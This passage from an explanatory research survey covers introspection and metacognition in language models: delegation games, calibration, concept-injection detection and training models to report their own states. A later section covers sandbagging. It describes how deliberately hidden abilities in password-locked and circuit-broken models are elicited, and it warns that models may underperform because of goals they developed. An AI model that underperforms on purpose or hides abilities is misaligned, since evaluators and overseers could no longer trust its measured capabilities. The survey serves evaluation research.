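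Suppose a model got 50 of 100 questions right in the baseline test, would give the same answers again, and has a teammate who gets half of all questions right. If the model delegated questions at random or not at all, the team would score about 50. The table shows three hypothetical strategies.

| | Delegates freely | Delegates rarely | Delegates all long questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers delegated (of 50) | 30 | 9 | 35 |
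| Right answers delegated (of 50) | 10 | 1 | 15 |
| Expected team score | 60 | 54 | 60 |
| Correlation of choice with correctness | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Discriminability d′ | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The model that delegates freely keeps 40 right answers and gains about 20 from its teammate, so it must have some information about which answers would be wrong. The model that rarely delegates can tell its errors from its right answers just as well, if we count a delegated error as a detection and a delegated right answer as a false positive. But it acts on that information so seldom that the team gains only 4 points. The third model does as well as the first without knowing anything about itself. It delegates every long question, a rule that anyone who could see the questions could follow. This works because half of the questions are long and the model gets most of those wrong.

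Ackerman mainly measures how a model's choice correlates with whether it answered the question correctly at baseline, after removing what surface features can explain. These features include the question's topic, length and share of non-alphabetic characters, and, for GPQA, human experts' difficulty ratings. For models whose answer probabilities are available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. With this correction, the model that delegates all long questions would score zero, because its choice depends only on length.

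Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 without its thinking mode, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. Many showed a statistically significant correlation, but few did on all four question sets, and the highest correlation for any model on any set was 0.3. Newer models generally did better.

A model can be confidently wrong, so whether its answer was right is only a rough guide to how sure it was. Ackerman therefore also used *entropy*, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the answer options. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one option and highest when it gives every option the same probability. The correlation between baseline entropy and the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. This correlation measures how far a model acts on its uncertainty, even if that uncertainty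 is misplaced.

Surface features often predicted delegation as well as the model's own uncertainty did, and models sometimes used them badly. Several delegated factual questions more often when the answer was a number, though they had done better than average on those questions. Nearly 30% of the features that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction, as this one did. Models that do this seem to delegate questions that look hard in general, without using their own record or uncertainty.

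Another weakness of the game is that delegating is one of the options for the model's next word, alongside the possible answers. The model might therefore delegate whenever no answer is strong, without any self-monitoring. To check this, Ackerman had some of the models first decide only whether to answer, then showed them the question again if they chose to answer it. The correlation with entropy shrank but mostly remained.

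Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were of getting each question right. Their stated confidence depended more on surface features than their delegation choices did, and in most cases less on entropy. Both differences suggest that the delegation game is the better test of self-knowledge. But not every choice test has this advantage. In a simpler version without a teammate, where a model could pass or risk losing a point, its choices depended more on how hard the question looked.

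### When the measure hides the ability

*How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, the first report on the game, measured success differently, comparing a model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer with its accuracy on the full set. A follow-up, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, found a gain for eight of 11 models on GPQA but for only two on SimpleQA. We would expect the reverse from people, who can often tell immediately whether they know a fact but may have to start on a reasoning problem before they can judge whether they can solve it.

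The two sets of questions differ in format as well as subject. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded when given a list of answers to choose from, and the models did much worse on the science questions when these were rewritten as short-answer questions. These results suggest that format matters more than the kind of knowledge, perhaps because seeing the right answer helps a model recognise whether it knows it.

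However, most of the apparent failure on short factual questions came from the scoring method. GPT-4o answered too many of the factual questions itself, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet delegated too many. DeepSeek's model too often changed a right answer to a wrong one between the baseline test and the game. These errors all reduce the gain in accuracy, but they don't show that the model can't tell what it knows. When the follow-up instead correlated each choice with baseline correctness, most models showed some ability on all four sets, and the differences between the sets were smaller. Ackerman's 2025 paper, which used more models and the controls for surface features, found no significant difference by subject or format, though the difference by format was close to significant (p = 0.08).

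The same is true of a stricter standard, which requires the team to do better than either member would alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet met it, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. A tester who used only this standard would have concluded that 16 of the 17 models lacked the ability.

### Predicting an answer in order to avoid it

A model can know that it will get a question wrong without knowing what answer it will give. Ackerman used the Second Chance Game to test whether models can predict their own answers. The model sees a question from the baseline test and a message that its earlier answer, which it can't see, was incorrect. It then has to give a different answer. To succeed, it must work out what it would normally answer and avoid that.

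Models change some answers whenever the prompt changes, so Ackerman compared telling models that their earlier answer was wrong with a neutral version, in which the answer had been lost in transmission. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but even the best achieved only about half of the possible increase.

A model could also do this by picking at random, picking something implausible or making its choice noisier. A model that knows its usual answer should instead tend to fall back on its second choice, without its probabilities becoming more spread out. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed all the checks on both multiple-choice sets. GPT-4o Mini is a small model, so size can't be the whole explanation, and Ackerman suspects that OpenAI's post-training plays a part. The probabilities needed for the checks aren't available for several of the strongest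 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

### Calibration

Researchers were studying models' confidence well before these games existed. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities large models gave to their multiple-choice answers matched their accuracy fairly well. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer.

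A model is *calibrated* if it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). A tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

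If a model assigns 90% confidence to half of its answers and 60% to the other half, and 60% of the answers in each half are right, its ECE is 0.15. A related measure, the *Brier score*, averages the squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the result, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

A poorly calibrated model can still be able to recognise its errors. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of somebody who states 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. This person is terribly calibrated, but their ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. *AUROC*, which Villuri and colleagues used for valid and invalid conclusions, here measures only how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores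 1.

The distinction matters because a tester can correct poor calibration without changing the model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) rescaled GPT-4o's answer probabilities using a separate set of 1,000 questions, which lowered its ECE to 0.046. Rescaling preserves the order of the confidence values, so the AUROC stays the same. A high ECE may therefore reflect a tendency to overstate confidence. A low AUROC is more serious, but it may apply to only one way of measuring the model's confidence.

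### Three readings of the same confidence

A tester can measure a model's confidence in an answer by asking for a percentage, recording the probability the model gives to the answer, or letting the model choose whether to answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) used all three methods on the same questions. Each model answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence in the answer. Later, the model saw its answer again and chose whether to show that answer to a user or say "I don't know".

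In four models that answered without reasoning first (GPT-4o, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-235B), answer probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated percentages. The models' choices were also somewhat informative, since every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points. On one set of questions, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time, so a tester who looked only at its stated confidence would have learned almost nothing, although its answer probabilities still distinguished right from wrong answers.

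Stated confidence predicted the model's later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This would happen even if stated confidence were an honest estimate of correctness, as long as the model withheld answers whenever its confidence fell below some threshold. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities could account for. When models had rated their confidence on a scale of verbal labels, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC of 0.64) but no longer separated right from wrong answers (0.49).

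Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence partly reflects its readiness to stand behind an answer. Some of the agreement between the confidence rating and the later choice may arise simply because both come from prompts that ask the model to judge an answer it can see. Either way, a stated percentage is a weak basis for concluding that a model doesn't know when it is wrong.

Answer probabilities are not always the best measure of a model's confidence. Models that reason at length resolve much of their uncertainty before they answer, so the final word can look almost certain even if the model was unsure earlier. Kumaran could make seven comparisons with such models, and in four of them stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than answer probability did.

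Timing and format also matter. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked ten fairly small open models, before they answered each question, how likely they were to get it right. The stated numbers had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, a readout from the models' activations reached a correlation of 0.73. But Yax and colleagues changed the format as well as training the models, so the difference doesn't show how much the models knew before training.

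### What a choice demands of a model

To choose well in the Delegate Game, a model needs not only self-knowledge but also the ability to judge its teammate, set a sensible threshold and follow unusual instructions. Most models delegated more to a better teammate, but some rarely delegated even to one who had always been right. OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering, GPT-5 most of all, and Ackerman thinks this may explain GPT-5's weak result. In the invented example above, a similar reluctance to delegate lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.27 without reducing discriminability, so Ackerman's figures probably understate what some of these models know about themselves.

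Claude Opus 4.1 had a different problem. When the prompt let it explain itself, it tracked the teammate's record reasonably well but made up its own record, giving it as 22% in one explanation and 64% in others. Its poor result may therefore have little to do with its ability to sense its own uncertainty.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested more directly whether models use their confidence. A right answer earned one point, passing earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost a number of points stated in the prompt. With a penalty of λ points, answering is better on average than passing only if the chance of being right is above λ ÷ (1 + λ). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, about 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, almost never passed, whatever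 the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made no real difference.

Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' choices and applied the formula to their stated confidence. This improved all ten models' scores on the very difficult test Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers take this as a sign that models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it. The improvement is only limited evidence for this, because the formula may have helped mainly by making the models pass more often. At penalties of 10 or more, every model's average score was still negative under the formula, so passing on every question would have scored higher. The models' stated confidence was also far too high, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.47 and 0.85.

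Other prompts get models to pass on questions readily. Kumaran and colleagues warned GPT-4o that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry, and it passed on 57% of the questions. The probability it had given to its answer beforehand predicted whether it would pass far better than the question's difficulty or wording did. When the researchers added a steering vector for high or low confidence to Gemma 3's activations, the share of questions it passed on ranged from 7% to 66.5%, which is evidence that an internal confidence signal drives the choice.

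Gemma 3 nearly failed another part of the same study, in which models were instructed to pass if their confidence was below a given threshold. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 passed on fewer than 5% of questions at all but the highest thresholds, and the threshold had no significant effect. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma 3 passed on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. The researchers chose the paraphrase that made it pass most often. This could have just made it more willing to pass, but its choices under that wording also followed its answer probabilities. They dropped Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it had passed on only 4% of questions in the earlier part, and did not look for a prompt that would make it pass more often.

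Models may also respond to risk when they can be careful by choosing a different answer instead of passing. Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and described one answer as risky. All three models shifted towards the other answer. By contrast, DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly reacted to penalties in Wang and colleagues' test. The model versions and tasks weren't the same, but one plausible reason for the difference is that post-training rewards models for answering, which makes them less likely to pass than to choose a cautious answer.

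### Difficulty that anyone can see

Choice tests can also make a model look more self-aware than it is. A model can avoid a question because it is plainly hard, just as a monkey can avoid a memory test because the delay is long, and neither choice requires self-knowledge. Ackerman's controls cover topic, length and apparent difficulty for people, but not questions that are easy for people and hard for language models in general. A model could recognise those questions from text about language models in its training data.

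In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) looked for this kind of shared knowledge. They asked 20 models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, whether they could solve each question in six sets of problems. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Once Moran and Whiting adjusted for overall ability, a model that said it could solve a question was hardly more likely to succeed than one that said it couldn't. Claude's judgments matched Gemini's results about as well as they matched Claude's own.

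The apparent exception was mathematics, where the models trained to reason had started solving the problem when asked how confident they were. Starting on a problem is a sensible way to find out whether one can solve it, but it doesn't show whether a model can tell in advance.

This test is demanding, and it can detect little when the models fail on the same questions. It also relies on a yes-or-no statement, one of the weaker measures of confidence. In half of the problem sets, a simple classifier that used only surface features of the models' written reasoning about their confidence predicted success at least as well as their final yes-or-no answers did, so the reasoning contained some information that the answers left out. Applying the same comparison to delegation would be more informative. If one model's choices predicted another model's errors as well as they predicted its own, Ackerman's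 correlations would reflect what language models in general find hard, and the game would not be evidence of privileged access.

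## Training models to report: revealing an ability or adding one

Macar and colleagues wanted to find out where a model's reports about itself come from. They used the concept injection test to compare models at different stages of training, including some that they trained further themselves.

### The stage of training that matters

The base version of Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injected thought on about 40% of trials with an injection and on 42% of trials without one, so its answers didn't indicate whether a thought had been injected. The released, post-trained version detected about 38% of the same kind of injections and made no false claims. Post-training mainly stopped the model from saying yes when there was nothing to detect.

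Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B to find the training stage responsible, because its developers have published a copy of the model from each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the model still answered yes more often without an injection than with one. This changed after *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a form of preference training that makes the preferred of two answers more probable relative to the rejected one.

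The researchers then took the copy from before preference training and trained it on 5,000 pairs in several ways. The table shows the detection rate minus the false positive rate.

| Further training of OLMo-3.1-32B | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Imitating the preferred answers only | −13.5 |
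| Imitating the rejected answers only | −16.2 |

Training on the preferred answers alone did not help, so the benefit must come from contrasting good answers with bad ones. The subject of the pairs hardly mattered. Training only on pairs about code gave a difference of 8.3 points, and training only on multilingual pairs gave 14.9. Oddly, learning which of two programs people prefer helped a model notice an injected thought, and Macar and colleagues did not find out why. Perhaps DPO teaches a model to hold back plausible but unfounded answers in general, including an unfounded "yes".

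The effect was also small, and it disappeared when the researchers changed one setting of the DPO training. Even the best version of OLMo both detected and named the concept in only 7% of injection trials. Their DPO training of Gemma3-27B's base version produced a difference of at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for the model Google released, so Google's post-training must include something else that matters.

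### A default "no" that injections can switch off

Macar and colleagues also traced how the released Gemma3-27B detects an injection. They used a tool that breaks a layer's computation into *features*, internal signals that each respond to a particular kind of text. They found two groups of features that work together.

The hundreds of thousands of features in the first group, which they call *evidence carriers*, sit mostly in the layers just after the injection and become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some respond to text related to the injected concept, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others respond to emphatic phrases. The second group, the *gates*, sits in later layers and pushes the model towards answering "no". In ordinary text, one of the main gates responds just before the "no" in phrases like "can't say no". Gates are most active without an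 injection. An injection activates the evidence carriers, which suppress the gates, so the model no longer defaults to "no".

The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they injected a concept but held the 200 strongest gate candidates at the level they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied the gates' suppressed state into runs without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. Changing the 200 features that push hardest towards "yes" made no real difference, which counts against the idea that an injection merely makes the model agreeable.

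Naming the concept depends largely on other parts of the model. To test naming separately, the researchers began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model complete the sentence. It named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time with the gates reset. A model can therefore fail to report an injection while holding most of the information needed to name the concept.

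The average detection rate also hides large differences between concepts. Of the 500 concepts tested, the model detected 55 at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. For example, it always detected garlic but never detected silk. When "mirrors" was injected, the model denied noticing anything and then discussed the limits of self-perception. A test of only a few concepts could have produced almost any detection rate, depending on which concepts were chosen.

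### Removing refusals and adding a vector

When Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma3-27B's activations associated with refusing requests, the model's detection rate for injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, which suggests that trained denial suppresses accurate reports. The share of injections that the model both detected and named rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False positives also rose, from 0% to 7.3%, so part of the gain may reflect a greater tendency to say yes. These tests used weaker injections than the main experiments because stronger ones made the altered model incoherent.

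Four other models also improved, but OLMo-3.1-32B gained only 14.6 percentage points (detection minus false positives) at its best setting, compared with 58.2 for Gemma3-27B. Removing a random direction generally did not help. Because the refusal direction supports a model's refusals of harmful requests, removing it is a way to study the model, not a safe way to improve it. The gates kept working without this direction, so the tendency to refuse and the default "no" seem to be separate obstacles.

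A second experiment dealt with denial more directly by training five models on about 1,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer affirmed that the model has something like internal states and the rejected answer denied it. All five models got better at telling injection trials from the others when the preferred answers claimed only a functional counterpart to human states, and four improved when the answers claimed internal states outright. False positives stayed near zero in both cases. Training the models to sound emotional mostly produced false claims, and training them to sound tentative had no effect. This is good evidence that trained denial, and not simply a flat or overconfident style, hides some of what these models can detect.

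Macar and colleagues got the largest gain by training a single vector and adding it to Gemma3-27B's activations on every trial. They trained it on 8,000 examples covering 400 concepts, half with an injection and half without. On 100 new concepts, the vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points with no false positives, and it raised the share of injections both detected and named by 54.7 points.

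This vector is the same on every trial, so it carries no information about whether a concept was injected or which one. The model must get that information from its own activations. The result is therefore strong evidence of an ability that ordinary prompts fail to bring out. But the vector may have done more than strengthen the original mechanism, because with it in place, the main gate was suppressed and features in later layers contributed more. The researchers suggest that the vector mainly makes the model more assertive in its reports when there is something to report.

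### Training a model to notice injections

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters to say whether a concept had been injected and to name it. The training covered 500 concepts and included trials with no injection, with random noise of the same size, and with prompts that suggested the wrong concept. Half of the examples were ordinary instructions, meant to preserve the models' other skills.

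On 121 new concepts, Qwen 2.5 32B's detection of injections rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, and it named the concept in 71.2% of trials. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3% detection. In the main test, no model falsely reported an injection on the clean trials. In a further check that varied the injection's position in the prompt, Gemma 2 9B had false positive rates of 4–6%, and when the researchers trained it on injections in an early layer, it reported an injection every time.

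Fonseca Rivera and Africa had predicted from a simple statistical model that detection could be learned. Suppose an experimenter adds a steering vector v at strength α, and activations already vary from prompt to prompt in a pattern described by the matrix Σ. The best possible detector then takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. How well it can do depends on the signal-to-noise ratio:

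signal-to-noise ratio = α × √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

An injection is easier to detect if it is strong, or if it points in a direction where activations normally vary little. The formula also implies that detection should rise steeply once the injection is strong enough. In Gemma 2 9B, detection rose from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

But a linear probe also computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold, so training a model to report injections could amount to building a probe inside it and connecting the probe to its answers. The transfer tests fit this explanation. When the researchers built concept vectors by other methods, Gemma 2 9B detected 64–96% of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but at most 9% of those that did not. It had learned to recognise a family of vectors rather than to detect anomalies in general.

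*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports somewhat broader transfer in small models. The models were trained only to identify which of several sentences had received an injection, but they also got better at judging which of two injections was stronger. Models trained on random noise instead of concepts learned nothing that generalised.

Elicitation should leave a model mostly unchanged apart from the ability in question, but the training in *Steering Awareness* had serious side effects. Gemma 2 9B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the training changes at 90% of full strength kept detection at 100% but raised the mathematics score only to 33.2%. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests instead of 1%, even without any injection. The ability to detect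 steering did not help the models resist it, and all five models tested became easier to steer towards wrong answers.

### Predicting behaviour, describing habits and explaining decisions

Injected concepts are artificial. Other researchers have trained models to report facts about their ordinary behaviour, but it is harder to establish what these models knew before the training.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models how they would answer hypothetical prompts. A model might see the start of a list of animals and be asked for the second letter of the animal it would name next, without first writing the animal down. Before training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

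The researchers also trained other models to predict the same behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same facts about Llama, managed 31.8%. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama did, so general capability can't explain the advantage. In another experiment, they took a GPT-4o trained to predict itself and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Without any examples of predictions about its new behaviour, the model's predictions matched that behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it had evidently learned more than a list of facts about itself.

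Binder and colleagues suggest that a model computes the answer it would give and then extracts the requested property from it. That would explain why the training failed for properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story the model would write. The training also did not consistently improve performance on most tasks in the Situational Awareness Dataset. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user.

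*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises two objections to this kind of evidence. First, a model may predict itself better than another model can because the two differ in training data or in what they learn easily, rather than because it introspects. Second, strong signs of introspection appeared only after fine-tuning, so it remains unclear whether models can introspect without it.

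In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as choosing risky gambles or writing insecure code, but not on self-reports. They then asked the models to describe themselves. Models trained on insecure code could say that the code they wrote was insecure, although no training example had said so.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments with the smallest training changes they could find. A minimal adjustment to a single layer was enough for models to describe their risk-taking correctly in all responses and their insecure code in 85%. A single steering vector worked about as well. But a vector that made a model describe its risk-taking did little for its reports about code, and vice versa. One possible explanation is that a vector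 that pushes a model towards risk also pushes it towards the word "risk" when somebody asks which it prefers. The vector could then cause both the habit and the description without the model examining its habit.

Random preferences with precise numerical weights make such a shortcut harder. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 invented decision-makers. For example, the models learned how "Macbeth" chooses between flats that differ in five respects, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers set the weight of each respect at random and never showed the weights to the models. They used each model's choices to estimate the weights it actually applied, and asked it in separate conversations to state them.

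After GPT-4o learned a set of preferences, the weights it reported had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights it used. The correlation was only 0.10 for the original GPT-4o, which had not learned these preferences, so common sense explains little of the result. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the model to report the correct weights for half of the decision-makers and tested it on the other half, where the correlation rose to 0.74. It also rose, from 0.46 to 0.71, for new decision-makers whose preferences the model had not been trained on. This second increase is encouraging but less clear, because a model could guess its own untrained preferences from common sense. The researchers leave open whether the models introspect at all, since learning a preference might also create a disposition to describe it.

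Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to explain what happens inside them. In one task, Qwen3-8B saw a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A" and had to say whether and how its answer would change without the hint. Before training, it predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint changed its answer in about half of them. Training raised the share of fully correct explanations from 8.9% to 83.4%. Llama-3.1-8B, trained in the same way to explain Qwen's answers, reached 58.1%. In another task, the model had to predict the effect of replacing some of its activations with those from a different sentence, and its score rose from 5.0% to 64.0%.

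These results suggest that a model has an advantage in explaining itself, but its close relatives may share that advantage. Llama-3-8B was as good as its close relative Llama-3.1-8B at describing what individual features in Llama-3.1-8B respond to. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B was worse. The advantage seems to come from having similar internals. Strictly speaking, even the self-explanations came from a relative, because the researchers trained a copy of the model to explain the unchanged original.

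### Signs that an ability was already there

In all of these studies, scores rise after training. Researchers who call this "eliciting" or "unlocking" an ability point to signs that the model already had it: training needed few examples, it changed few parameters, the skill transferred to new cases, or the mechanism existed before training.

| Study | Examples used | What the training changed | Transfer |
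|---|---|---|---|
| Macar and colleagues (added vector) | 8,000 | One vector | To new concepts |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | 13,656, half of them ordinary instructions | Small adjustments in many parts of the model | To new concepts, but only for similar vectors |
| Binder and colleagues | 30,000 | Small adjustments in Llama; undisclosed for OpenAI's models | To new prompts and changed behaviour, but not to most other tests |
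| Plunkett and colleagues | 50 or 100 sets of weights | Undisclosed | To preferences nobody had trained |
| Li and colleagues | Tens of thousands | Small adjustments or all parameters | To new features and whole activations |

Training on a small number of examples is the most convincing evidence that a model already had an ability when the examples could not contain the answers. The 50 sets of weights that Plunkett and colleagues used as examples contain no information about the random weights of the other 50 decision-makers, so that information must already have been in the model. The training could have added only a better sense of how to put the weights into numbers. When the examples could contain the answers, a capable model may just be learning a new and easy task quickly.

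The number of parameters changed in training is weak evidence of whether training revealed an ability or added one. Bozoukov and colleagues gave a model a new preference for risk, and the matching self-description, by adding one vector, so a tiny change can add something new. But a tiny change can't store much information. The single fixed vector added to Gemma3-27B has no room for separate instructions about 100 unseen concepts, which makes it good evidence that training revealed an ability the model already had.

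Success on new concepts shows only that a model has not memorised the old ones. All the concept vectors in these experiments are made the same way, so a detector newly built by training could also work on new concepts. Transfer to a different kind of vector, or to a different question about the same state, would be stronger evidence that the ability existed before training. By that standard, the detector in *Steering Awareness* looks largely added by training, while the training by Plunkett and colleagues seems largely to have revealed an existing ability. The models that Binder and colleagues trained fall in between, because they could track changes in their own behaviour but didn't get better at most other tests of self-knowledge.

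Whether training reveals an ability or adds one depends on what counts as an existing mechanism. An injection always leaves traces in later layers. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that their base model already transformed injected vectors almost as predictably as the trained model did, and they conclude that training redirected an existing computation. But the transformed vectors from the base model did not trigger detection in the trained one. The regular traces show that information about the injection was available in the base model, but they don't show that the model used it.

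The gates in Gemma3-27B are a better candidate, since they affect the model's answers before any special training. Their characteristic response to injections is much weaker in the base version, and Macar and colleagues conclude that post-training developed the mechanism rather than just bringing it out. They also conclude that their added vector revealed an ability in the released model. These conclusions are compatible, because whether an ability was "already there" depends on which version of the model is meant. Google's post-training appears to have installed an ability to detect injections, along with habits that hide much of it, and a small amount of further training then revealed more of that ability.

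*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having an ability if it shows it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. A prompt that asks a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not. The same test can be applied to training by checking whether the examples supply the ability. The preference pairs about internal states seem to supply little of it. Thousands of labelled injections seem more likely to supply it, unless the training leaves almost no room to store what they teach, as with the single added vector.

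### Hiding an ability on purpose

Researchers can check how well elicitation works by hiding an ability in a model. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with *password-locked models*, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. Because the password reveals the full ability, they could measure how much of it each elicitation method recovered without the password.

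For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations in one subject also unlocked performance in others, even when these had different passwords. Even training on the weak model's own poor answers slightly improved performance on two of the four tasks. Those answers could hardly have taught the model anything, so the training must have weakened the lock.

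Demonstrations require somebody who knows the right answer. Without demonstrations, Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training favours the correct ones. This often worked for programming but did badly on mathematics, where the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reinforce. The same problem could affect introspection, because a model that almost always answers "no" will produce few correct detections to reinforce.

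In a toy task with very small models, those locked from the beginning of their training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on *circuit-broken* ones, in which further training also disrupts the internal representations when the password is missing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities in that study, while adding steering vectors failed. Only fine-tuning recovered the ability to write code, so a tester who relied on prompts would have concluded that those models could not program.

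Le and colleagues then showed that steering had failed partly because of the technique used. They set the activations along a chosen direction to their value when the model answers honestly, instead of adding a vector. In eleven password-locked models, this restored 94–101% of the lost performance on multiple-choice questions, as much as fine-tuning did. When they moved the value gradually in one model, performance didn't change for roughly the first half of the shift and then jumped, so a weaker intervention in the right direction would have found no hidden ability. On models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, the method recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap. It failed on circuit-broken models because they disrupted their representations again in later layers.

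This method needs examples of the model answering honestly, but a tester who can get those with the password doesn't need elicitation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes an alternative that needs no training or demonstrations. The tester writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue, which partly restores the hidden ability. Macar and colleagues used the same technique to have Gemma3-27B complete a claim of detection, which also brought out knowledge that the model's own answers often left out.

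Elicitation methods that work on locked models may not work on other models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that abilities may be easier to elicit from locked models than from models that underperform because of goals they have developed or reasoning they do during the test. In the introspection experiments, reports also seem to be blocked in more than one way, since the habit of refusing and the default "no" suppress them separately.

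None of these studies hid an ability to introspect behind a password. Researchers could do this with a model trained to detect injections, then compare how many examples it takes to recover the ability with how many an otherwise identical model needs to learn it from nothing. If recovery took ten examples and learning took thousands, they could count how many an ordinary released model needs and see which of the two models it resembles.

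## Reading the answer from inside the model

Training a model to report its states changes the model, so a higher score afterwards may be due to the training. Researchers with access to a model's internals can instead leave it unchanged and look for the answer before the model puts it into words. But many of the tools that read activations are themselves trained, so it can still be unclear whether a method reveals an ability or adds one.

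The table lists the main readouts, from the written answer inwards.

| Readout | What the tester looks at | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled word | The answer the model writes | Ordinary use |
| Answer probabilities | How likely each possible answer was | Next-word probabilities, which only some companies provide |
| Logit lens | The words a middle layer's activations would produce | Activations and the model's final weights |
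| Linear probe | One property, read as a weighted sum of activations | Activations and labelled examples |
| Jacobian Lens | The words an activation makes more likely, now or later | The whole model, to compute how each layer affects the output |
| Activation Oracle | A second model's answer to a question about the activations | Activations and the means to fine-tune a copy of the model |

### From written numbers to probabilities

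Even the smallest step inside the model, reading its probabilities instead of its written answers, can change the result. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell (2026) had the small model Llama-3.2-3B hold 40 conversations about everyday topics like meal planning, with another model playing the user. After each of the ten turns, Martorell asked the model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, from 0 to 9. The model never saw its earlier ratings.

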